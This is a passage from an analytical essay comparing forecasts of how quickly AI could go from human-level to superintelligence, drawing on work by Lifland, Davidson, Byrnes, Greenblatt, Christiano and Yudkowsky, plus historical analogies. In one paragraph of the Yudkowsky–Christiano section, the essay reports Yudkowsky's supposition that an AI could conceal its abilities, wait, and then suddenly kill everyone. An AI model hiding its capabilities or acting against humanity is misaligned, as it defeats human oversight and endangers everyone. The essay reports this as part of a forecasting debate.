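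So even after the correction, Byrnes can still ask what 1,700 capable people would be doing for 118 years. Lifland estimated that people already put hundreds or perhaps low thousands of person-years of relevant work into frontier AI each year, and he thought getting from the first importantly useful AI to superintelligence would probably take more than one year of that progress. After allowing for diminishing returns, scarce computing power and the parallelization penalty, he put the minimum in the thousands of person-years and the likely figure much higher. He placed Byrnes's picture at roughly his own 95th percentile for speed.

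This argument is reasonable if superintelligence comes from something like today's AI. Byrnes rejects that premise, so the pace of work on language models is weak evidence for him. But the argument supports an estimate of thousands of person-years far better than one of 200,000, and most of the difference comes from the growth rule behind the 95 years.

### Effective compute, an older unit

In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson had measured the gap in a different unit, *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If new algorithms need only a tenth of the computing power to train an equally good system, effective compute rises tenfold even if the number of chips stays the same.

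Davidson mainly studied an earlier stretch of AI progress than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. His takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could automate all of them. His best guess was that training AI to reach the 100% threshold would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to reach 20%, though he considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how long takeoff would last by dividing this gap by the rate at which effective compute would grow.

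Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 10,000-fold in eight years without help from AI. A more careful model with more bottlenecks raised this to twelve years, and letting AI automate some of the work reduced it to five. AI therefore made this growth about 2.4 times as fast on average. That figure also includes the effects of better hardware and higher spending, so it isn't quite the research multiplier. When Davidson varied all the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median takeoff was about three years. He guessed that superintelligence would follow within a year, mainly because AI would multiply the effort going into software more than tenfold.

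If we know how fast people improve algorithms, we can convert a gain in effective compute into the time people would need to achieve it without AI. A 10,000-fold gain is about thirteen doublings. Davidson estimated that software progress provides roughly one doubling a year. At that pace, people with fixed hardware would need about thirteen years. They would need longer if each doubling were harder than the last.

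Effective compute also has a weakness as a unit, because it assumes that enough computing power could make up for worse algorithms. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt this. By analogy, they say Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still never play as well as the best chess programs. If old algorithms could never produce some abilities with any amount of computing power, the gap in effective compute is infinite, and the unit fails just as human-only time does for discoveries that humans could never make.

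In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post on the main lessons of his research, Davidson also argued that a slow takeoff would mean full automation is hard to reach. AI progress was already very fast, he wrote, and would probably get faster. If even ten years of it weren't enough to get from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, the last 80% must be far harder than the first 20%. In his model, he found it difficult to produce a takeoff longer than ten years unless training an AI capable of full automation with 2020 algorithms would take at least 10^38 arithmetic operations, a hundred times his median estimate of 10^36. When he lowered the median to 10^31, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose from about 25% to about 40%.

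These numbers are now mostly outdated. In 2023, Davidson thought AI was unlikely to be able to do all cognitive tasks before 2030. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that newer data moves his model's median date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### What the forecasters changed

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April forecast with the model introduced in that post. The new model derives the pace of takeoff from how quickly AI's research taste improves and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, rather than starting with a guess at how long each stage would take humans working without AI. It also lets computing power grow, which the April forecast held fixed.

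The median takeoff was slower in the December model than in the April forecast. In April, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, compared with 1.2 times in December's median case if only research taste improves. If the first doubling takes three months, going from a multiplier of 5 to one of 2,000, about nine doublings, would take under ten months at the April ratio and just over five years at the December one. Growing computing power and better coding make the December takeoff faster than this, and the model's probability of a takeoff as fast as the April median was still 38%.

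Most of the change came from one input, how quickly AI improves at research taste. In April the forecasters had inferred this rate from their guess about the first stage. In December they estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures, which is better evidence, although those measures may not resemble research taste.

They also found that their separate model of when the superhuman coder would arrive had mistakenly and implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. Correcting this, and expecting less help from AI before the coder arrived, pushed the forecast arrival back by about two years. Lifland used his judgement to adjust the December results for things the model left out, such as AI's effect on hardware production. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI that can replace a company's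 whole coding staff, and a 60% chance within three years.

The forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the dates only slightly but added two kinds of evidence: how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, and how fast AI revenue is growing.

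The largest revision came in November, after the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even under the most aggressive version of their model three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028.

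The 1.7 applies to overall progress, which includes growth in computing power, so it isn't the research multiplier. If software supplies half of overall progress, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in April 2025, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This is evidence about *m* before AI has taken over research, and so mainly about when takeoff begins. It is a weak test of the 95 years, which start with an AI researcher that nobody has built yet.

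Others read the news more cautiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier, but he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that the forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He wrote that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

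## The case that little research is needed

*Foom & Doom 1*, which Steve Byrnes published in June 2025, gives his estimate of 0–30 person-years. His count starts when a new kind of AI first does something impressive enough to persuade many people that it leads to human-level intelligence, such as helping with AI research or opening up a large new market. Language models passed that point years ago. Before the new kind reaches it, Byrnes expects it to be about as prominent as probabilistic programming is today. That branch of AI has a few good benchmark results, some niche commercial uses and a small group of enthusiasts.

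Byrnes expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to learn in roughly the way a human brain does, so he calls it "brain-like AGI". His test for AGI is whether an AI can, as people can, write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without a more intelligent being assigning it tasks. He doesn't expect a language model ever to manage that alone.

### One algorithm for everything

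Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such an AI is possible. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it all runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and learns to see, speak and plan. The instructions for building it have to fit into the genome, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. It is also very general, since people with unmodified brains invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the savannah.

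Byrnes expects an AGI to learn new kinds of work much as people do. A person can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, without any research to redesign the human brain. Forecasters who expect language models to become superintelligent usually assume that AI will do the research needed to master each new kind of work. If Byrnes is right, much of that research is unnecessary.

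Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed objections in the comments, doubted that this difference matters much. He argued that if AI can quickly and cheaply train another AI to run a restaurant, the result is the same as if the first one had learned on the job. Byrnes replied that it often won't be quick or cheap. Developers might have to collect emails and files from hundreds of successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in, neither of which human restaurateurs have needed.

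Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist even though no one has found it. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he lists a few that arguably did, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Hard problems can also have short answers. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has long carried a million-dollar prize, but its proof could still be short. His best argument is the cortex. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of contradictory theories of what its layers do, and none has produced a simulation of any practical use. So at least one powerful learning algorithm exists that people have failed to find despite decades of trying.

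This reply counters the claim that nothing is left to discover, but it gives less reason to think that the discovery will be quick once it begins. Greenblatt pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting there took many years of research.

Another commenter objected more specifically that the brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, and that the genome has plenty of room for 20. Evolution works by small steps, so each innovation must have been useful when it first appeared. Researchers could therefore find a few of them, have a weak or very expensive AGI, and then spend years looking for the others. Byrnes answered that a system with important parts missing wouldn't look impressive, because to impress people it would have to do things that language models can't. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam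 engine. Engineers developed the engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

The comparison supports Byrnes's argument only if most of the pieces are essential. A steam engine, for example, still runs without a governor, though badly. Byrnes can accept that the 20 innovations will take decades to find, as long as nearly all of them come before the system looks impressive. So the dispute is about when the research happens, and knowing that the cortex is simple doesn't settle it.

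### Why the hard part might come first

Byrnes thinks most of the research comes early because of how the new AI would learn. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of a text written by people, and the model outputs what it predicts. It therefore picks up human abilities quickly, but Byrnes thinks it struggles to get far beyond what people already know.

He argues that people don't learn like this. If Bob says something that Alice doesn't understand, she asks him what he means instead of repeating it whenever the same situation comes up. Children don't even need an example to copy. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had never been exposed to a grammatical language created one, now called Nicaraguan Sign Language.

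Byrnes's model for the new AI is AlphaZero, a program that started from random moves and learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It took a lot of research to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more than further training to get it far beyond any human. Byrnes expects an AI that learns everything this way to be useless for most of its development, since people would notice it only once it had mastered language and could do intellectual work that language models can't. He says every obstacle he can imagine between such a system and superintelligence would also have kept it from being noticed.

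Greenblatt read the history of board games differently, noting that computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go, and that programs relying on human games and rules of thumb got fairly close to the best players. From AlphaZero's training, he estimated that ten times as much computing power raised its skill by 2 to 4 standard deviations among human Go players. He thought that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations, would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expected slower gains around the level of the top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the same 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

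How easily a company could scale up 40,000-fold depends on how much computing power the first human-level system needs. Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could be trained on a single gaming graphics card, using about a thousandth of the computing power that went into a leading language model in 2022. If he is right, a company could scale up 40,000-fold in a data centre it already owns. If the first system already needs the whole data centre, the company would have to wait for new chips or find better algorithms. Much of Byrnes's case depends on the graphics-card estimate, which he says he isn't defending in the post.

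Greenblatt also thought developers would mix the two ways of learning. They could give a brain-like algorithm far more human text than any person could read, which would make it useful earlier, while it was still fairly weak, and so make takeoff more gradual. Byrnes replied with another thought experiment, in which surgeons gave Alice a module that made her repeat whatever Bob said. He thought the module would hinder her understanding. He expected a hybrid AI to be no better than a language model, in which case its arrival wouldn't mark the start of takeoff. Greenblatt answered that people learn a great deal from one another, and that developers only need some way to benefit from human data, which doesn't have to involve making the AI repeat it. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because Byrnes ruled out one crude way of using the data and developers would try many.

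### What would slow it down?

According to Byrnes, if a brain-like AI reached roughly human level, its developers could improve it with hardly any new ideas. They could give it more neurons, run it faster, make it more interested in ideas than in status, copy it, and merge what the copies learn. He imagines the result as a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who can read each other's minds.

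But developers could use most of these methods before the AI reached human level. An inefficient version running on a thousand chips might do useful work years before an efficient version could do the same work on one. Developers would then run weak systems at enormous scale, followed by somewhat better ones, and takeoff would be gradual. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano.

His reply explains why he demands that anyone who predicts a gradual takeoff name a specific rate-limiter. If speed is an easy way to make AI more capable, developers will already be using it, so something else must be limiting the rate of progress. The same is true of copying and every other easy improvement. For progress to be gradual, at least one necessary improvement must be slow to achieve. He acknowledges that the rate-limiter might be 10,000 small obstacles instead of a single large one, but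 considers this unlikely if intelligence has a simple core.

Greenblatt expected that developers would take a while to make brain-like AI efficient. The first such system to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime. It could do impressive work, but its developers wouldn't have enough chips to run a million copies of it until they made the algorithm more efficient. He predicted that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would use a much bigger cluster to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research.

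A comment on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that the computing power a brain uses in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025. A thousand times as much would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford but a small team couldn't. So if an AI that inefficient works at all, a company might well build it before anyone works out an efficient one.

Byrnes expects the efficient version to follow quickly because of a "neuroscience overhang". Neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he argues that once researchers understand in outline how it works, they can look up the tricks they are missing. Greenblatt considered this possible but unlikely. Nobody knows whether those papers describe the right details, and that is hard to tell without the outline. Still, Greenblatt named a plausible rate-limiter, as Byrnes had asked, and they now disagree about how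 long it would last.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

Unlike most arguments for a fast takeoff, Byrnes's doesn't depend on AI speeding up AI research. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, he expects recalcitrance to fall steeply when the new kind of AI appears, so an ordinary amount of optimization power is enough to make takeoff fast.

Suppose 20 people need eighteen months to cross the gap, which is 30 person-years of work. After twelve months, their AI becomes good enough at AI research to speed up the remaining work tenfold. The last six months of work then take about eighteen days. Self-improvement has cut the takeoff from eighteen months to a little over twelve, and even an infinitely fast AI researcher couldn't have saved more than six months. In the AI 2027 forecast, help from AI turns more than a century of research into about a year.

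Byrnes disagrees with Yudkowsky about this too, although he shares many of Yudkowsky's conclusions. Yudkowsky put great weight on how far AI would surpass humans at AI research. Byrnes thinks that an AI that skilled would already have the general ability that makes it good at everything else, so the controversial part of the takeoff would be over by then.

Byrnes expects training to take an AI from random settings to adult level in a couple of weeks, even though a human brain takes decades to mature, because developers would have a strong incentive to speed up the process before attempting a long run. He doesn't think a new superintelligence would know everything. If nobody had taught it about cryptocurrency, for example, it might need a day to become a better expert than any human. He counts that day as the AI's own study, not as part of the research needed to build it.

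Greenblatt put about 3% on an extreme version of this story, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He gave a 10% chance that some breakthrough will produce a jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance of such a jump at any time before extremely powerful superintelligence. So someone can reject Byrnes's central scenario and still take sudden jumps seriously.

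### How much of the work is searching

Lifland based his much larger estimate on how much work people already put into frontier AI each year. One could reply that this total reflects blind trial and error more than the difficulty of the problem.

Suppose a field has 1,000 plausible ideas, one of them works, and each takes two person-years to test. Finding the one that works will take about 1,000 person-years on average. If a sound theory rules out all but ten ideas, it will take about eleven, even though the working idea is equally simple in both cases.

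This makes the gap smaller only if the people who cross it have such a theory, because dead ends are part of the research total. Byrnes has some reason to expect that they will, since anyone who gets a brain-like system working can compare it with a real brain. Language model researchers have no finished example to copy, so their research totals may be a poor guide to his case. But his argument depends on researchers being able to work out from the comparison what to try next.

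Christiano made a guess that fits this reply, even though he expects a gradual takeoff. In 2018, he wrote that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and general software of 2017, could plausibly have nearly matched the best AI of 2017 within three years (quoted by Byrnes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post). That is 60 person-years for ideas that took the field 27 years. Nobody can run this experiment, and the students would have been catching up with AI far below human level. But the guess shows how someone can believe both that progress is gradual and that the ideas alone require little work. On this view, most of the 27 years went into waiting for better computers and more data.

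### Where the progress in language models came from

Byrnes wrote the February post to test that view on language models. If thousands of small discoveries had made their algorithms thousands of times more efficient, a new kind of AI would probably need a similar number of discoveries, and the gap would be large. But the gap could be small if researchers had come close to the limit soon after they started.

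Published estimates seemed to suggest that AI progress came from many discoveries. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an estimate that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much efficiency each had added, and found that these innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. From other published work, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. Together these explain at most a factor of 100, leaving at least a factor of 220 unexplained.

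They attributed most of the rest to a few innovations whose advantage grows with scale. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Byrnes illustrates how this can be mistaken for a steady supply of new ideas. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018. A company that adopts transformers in 2018 and then only buys more chips will appear to have made its algorithms ten times better by 2025, even if nobody there has had a new idea. A summary of the study, MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, says that growth in computing power, not a long series of small innovations, may be behind what looks like algorithmic progress.

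Byrnes estimated that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, had made training only about ten times as efficient, or about 30% a year. As a check, he looked at *nanochat*, a recent program that matches the 2019 language model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggested this breakdown:

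| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Software better fitted to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied together | 600 |

He chose these guesses to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He wrote the post quickly, has never trained a language model, and raised his main estimate from 3–5x to 10x after readers objected. One reader listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and estimated that one of them alone gave a gain of about 2x. A member of the research team replied that their study stopped in 2023, before most of these techniques mattered. Others suspected that small experiments miss improvements that help only large models.

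The post also leaves out some of the biggest changes because they are hard to express as efficiency. For example, training models to reason at length before answering gave them abilities that earlier models hardly had. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms under "algorithmic progress", and calls the term a bit of a misnomer. Producing better data takes work, so a full count of the research would include it.

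Even if Byrnes is right about the past, people can draw opposite conclusions about takeoff. A commenter thought that if new algorithms bring only modest gains without more chips, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of improvements, and takeoff would be slow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says that such algorithms can be part of a plausible argument for or against a software intelligence explosion. Byrnes gets a fast takeoff from the same evidence because he thinks the new kind of AI would need little computing power and no human training data. He also has to assume that its limit lies above superintelligence, because language models could have approached their own limit quickly and still, by his own account, stopped short of superintelligence.

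### What 2026 did to the premise

Byrnes's estimate matters much less if language models become superintelligent first. In June 2025 he wrote that they never would, whatever developers added to them, and that everyone would find this out quite soon. He also doubted that language models would discover the new kind of AI, because he expected them to remain just a handy research tool.

That last prediction now looks wrong. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with a tool of that sort. The estimate covers research on language models and doesn't directly measure progress in the search for a different algorithm, but the same models can write code and run experiments for both.

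Byrnes had already softened his position somewhat by February 2026, when he spoke to Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. He said he had never had a strong view on how far language models would get, but that their current abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He also stopped saying that they would "plateau". Chess programs keep getting better at chess, he said, and language models might likewise keep improving without ever matching people in certain respects.

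Byrnes still thinks language models are limited in their ability to build new knowledge on top of new knowledge. He imagines sealing millions of them in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humans in a comparable position invented language, science and a global economy. Byrnes thinks the models would fail because they can keep new ideas only in their notes and the text in front of them, while most of their knowledge is in their *weights*, the numbers set during training. Shapira suggested that a separate program could collect those notes and retrain the model every few days. Byrnes answered that a field nobody has invented yet has no human text to train on, so the model would have to choose which of its own ideas to learn from, and he doubted that a language model could keep choosing well.

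Nobody can run the box experiment, but he offered a smaller test. He guessed that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and put none of it on the internet, Anthropic's coding agent would be worse at using it than he would be.

Then language models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Byrnes addressed this in the summer, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* and the discussion below it. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries many solutions and developers strengthen whatever led to a correct one. Byrnes argued that even if half of the computing power for training went into RL, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that the model takes in, with the rest coming from imitation. He noted that mathematicians could follow an AI's solution to a problem about distances between points using concepts they already had, whereas AlphaZero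 went beyond centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour runs.

Readers objected that a small amount of information can matter a lot. A model gains far more from learning how to reason than from learning which pastry a bakery is known for. Byrnes agreed that reinforcement learning makes models much better at what companies care about.

One of Byrnes's own examples shows how much reinforcement learning can improve reliability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and a model trained only by imitation gets each step right 10% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 10^20 attempts, which is effectively never. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 95% per step, the model will solve the problem 36% of the time. Byrnes reasonably says that this isn't a genuinely new way of solving the problem, but it makes a huge practical difference. A language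 model that only combined known ideas, but did so far more reliably than people do, could still speed up AI research many times over, and so be a seed AI.

The results of 2026 have therefore narrowed his premise without refuting it. He remains confident that language models won't invent technology centuries ahead of ours or settle the galaxy. He only leans towards thinking they couldn't wipe out humanity, and he admits he finds it hard to turn the limit he has in mind into predictions about what they will do. His view still allows for language models to transform AI research without reaching the kind of superintelligence he describes. If they do transform it, they may also find the brain-like algorithm, and his 0–30 person-years would then begin when AI already does much of the research.

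## What history suggests: evolution, technology and sudden jumps

Byrnes and Greenblatt mostly argue about how learning algorithms work, but many other people argue from precedent. They choose a *reference class*, a set of past events that they think takeoff will resemble. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how easily this turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's precedent with its own. One side says AI is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, so takeoff will be slow, and the other says it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans, so takeoff will be fast.

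Anyone who uses a historical precedent has to explain why its resemblance to AI takeoff matters. They also have to say what it implies about the total amount of research required, because an event can be sudden even after an enormous amount of work.

### From chimpanzees to humans

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about seven million years ago, after animals had already been evolving for nearly 500 million years. Language, mathematics and nuclear weapons all came in the last 1.4% of that history. Yudkowsky concludes that very little extra optimization by natural selection produced a huge gain in ability. Selection adds genes slowly, so the change must have been a fairly small addition to a brain like a chimpanzee's.

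Brain size alone doesn't explain the gain. According to the same essay, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, which are only somewhat cleverer, and roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who took over the planet. On this view, developers could make their models a hundred times larger several times with modest results, then get something completely different from the next hundredfold increase.

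If AI research followed the same proportions, the corresponding period would be about one year, or 1.4% of the field's seventy-year history. The essay rightly calls this comparison forced, since nobody knows how many years of research equal a million years of natural selection.

Even if we accept the analogy, it suggests only that little research separates a chimpanzee-like AI from a human-like one. Takeoff begins at about the human level, where the evolutionary record stops, so Yudkowsky must also assume that small amounts of research would keep producing large gains beyond that level. They might, since there is no reason to think that the first species able to build a civilisation is anywhere near the best possible design for doing so.

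Comparing what humans and chimpanzees have achieved also exaggerates the difference between their brains. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a power station. Most of what separates us from chimpanzees today is knowledge accumulated since those brains evolved. Yudkowsky accepts this, and finds it striking that brains selected for chipping hand axes were good enough for nuclear physics.

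In *Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 blog post, Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the ability to make technology or pass on knowledge, since neither does much for their chances of having offspring. There may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both, but evolution did not favor them. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they will make such changes as soon as they find them. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally hires some salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Most companies that care about profit would have hired salespeople sooner.

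Yudkowsky answered in September 2021, in a live commentary on the post that led to his conversation with Christiano. He granted that progress might look somewhat different when people are deliberately aiming for general ability, but he called the rest an argument from ignorance. If evolution is a bad guide to AI, we should be less sure that AI progress will be sudden, but that doesn't give us a reason to expect it to be smooth.

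I think Christiano's reply succeeds against the claim about suddenness, but it also implies that if simple changes would have been enough to transform chimpanzees, it would have taken little work to make them much more capable. Developers looking for those changes would find them earlier and one at a time, which would make the gain more gradual without increasing the total research needed.

### Why chimpanzees have so little culture

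The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply by asking whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will keep pursuing every simple, powerful improvement to AI. He put the probability of a yes at about 50% for the first question and 30% for the second.

If Christiano needs both answers to be yes, and they are independent, his reply has a 15% chance of being right. A reader asked why Ngo hadn't become 85% confident in Yudkowsky's argument. Ngo had moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, partly because he doubted he had found the right questions. Another reader pointed out that a "yes" to the first question could just as well support a fast takeoff, since it would mean that simple changes can have enormous effects. One commenter then suggested that Ngo had been too quick to make so much depend on that question.

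He also considered three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gave a 40% probability to culture not being very useful until a species has other skills, 45% to evolution failing to select for it, and 15% to cultural skills being too complex to evolve without a lot of groundwork.

The first explanation has some simple mathematics behind it. Suppose each animal copies a skill correctly with probability p. On average, the skill is then passed along a chain of 1/(1 − p) animals:

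| Chance of copying correctly | Average length of the chain |
|---|---|
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Steady gains in accuracy therefore produce a sudden gain in how much a group can accumulate. Evolution hadn't missed any improvements in this case, so careful optimization wouldn't prevent a similar jump in AI. Developers could improve an AI's reliability by a few percentage points and suddenly find that it can build on its own work for months.

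The second explanation supports Christiano. Speaking is useless without a listener, listeners risk being deceived, and the benefits go largely to the group. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so it might not produce culture even if culture would be very valuable. Ngo wasn't fully convinced, because other kinds of cooperation face the same obstacles and still evolved, often beginning among relatives.

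Ngo was more sceptical that people will avoid evolution's mistake. Many AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limits. Computing power keeps growing while an idea is neglected, so if the idea makes better use of large computers than its rivals, it will produce a bigger jump the later researchers adopt it. If it mainly replaces computing power, cheaper chips will already have delivered much of the gain. Ngo thought AI had probably moved towards the first case. He also worried that developers would train AI on whatever was easiest to measure and hope that other skills followed, which is roughly how evolution produced humans.

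### A mediocre version first

Christiano bases his own forecast on how technology develops. Someone who can build an impressive machine could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. He applies this to self-improvement too, arguing that an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. The mediocre one will already have sped up research, so the great one will arrive in a world that is changing quickly.

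He turned this into a forecast that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output now takes about 25 years to double.

| Time for output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years | 2.8% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano called this a "slow" takeoff, although growth of 19% a year would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. According to the essay, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

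He also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI changes the world sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this is true only if we count backwards from superintelligence. If we count forwards from 2021, people who expected a slow takeoff usually expected the big changes later than Yudkowsky did.

His main objection was that an almost finished technology can have almost no effect. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

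Society can also delay the effects of AI progress. Yudkowsky noted that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps very little when the remaining delay is bureaucratic. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing might conceal its abilities and wait, but it might act if it could hide everything. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, without growth ever reaching 19%.

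Christiano and Yudkowsky could both be right about the underlying progress. The essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, and the rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. If human-only research also produces one tripling a year, both steps take one year of human-only research, despite their different effects. Economic output shows when AI becomes useful, but the total amount of research can be large or small either way.

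### How often technology has jumped

In a survey published in 2020, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for sudden jumps in several dozen historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. They measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain. If the record length for a ship had been rising by one metre a year and a new ship beat it by 110 metres, the jump would count as 110 years.

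A survey of technological trends found ten well-supported jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at unusually high temperatures. These numbers don't give the probability that a randomly chosen technology will jump, because the researchers chose many of the trends after someone suggested they might contain a jump. The survey does show that technological progress isn't always gradual, though large jumps are uncommon.

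The size of a jump is also a poor guide to how much time or labour it took. Measured by energy per kilogram, the first nuclear weapons were equivalent to thousands of years of progress in explosives at the earlier rate. The Manhattan Project built them in about three years, employing more than 100,000 people at its peak.

The result also depends on the measure. Nuclear weapons suddenly made it possible to destroy a city with one aircraft, but early ones were so expensive that AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive energy per dollar.

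### Chain reactions and AlphaZero

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, built in Chicago in 1942. A splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split directly causes. If k is below 1, each initial split leads to a total of 1/(1 − k) splits, the same formula as for copying skills. That is 100 splits when k is 0.99 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. When k is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after a thousand rounds of splitting.

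An hour before the builders had a reactor that could keep a reaction going, they had one that couldn't but was otherwise almost as good, as Christiano would predict. Yudkowsky uses this to show that a smooth change in the design can cause a sudden change in behaviour.

The example also supports Christiano's view a little. The Chicago reactor's first self-sustaining chain reaction produced only about half a watt, and engineers needed more than a decade of further work to generate useful amounts of nuclear electricity. A seed AI could likewise begin to sustain its own improvement while each round remained slow.

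AlphaZero, Byrnes's model for the new kind of AI, is harder to classify. It became superhuman at chess within hours of training, which resembles a very fast takeoff, but it was perhaps only two years ahead of the trend in chess programs. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, the usual measure of playing strength, and chess programs had been gaining very roughly 50 points a year. Critics thought the match conditions were unfair to Stockfish, which would make the real lead smaller.

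Christiano's 2018 post has a good answer to the training-run version of the argument. The important measure is how much better a new system is than the best one somebody could have trained six months earlier. How quickly the new system learned is almost irrelevant, because the earlier one would have learned quickly too.

Go is a better example for Yudkowsky. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, used few ideas that were new to AI, yet it was far ahead of previous Go programs. Many people had worked on chess programs, which improved gradually for decades. Go had attracted less effort until DeepMind brought much more money and computing power to it. The two games fit the view that jumps are more likely where few people have been trying, though two examples can't establish it.

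### The Industrial Revolution and GDP

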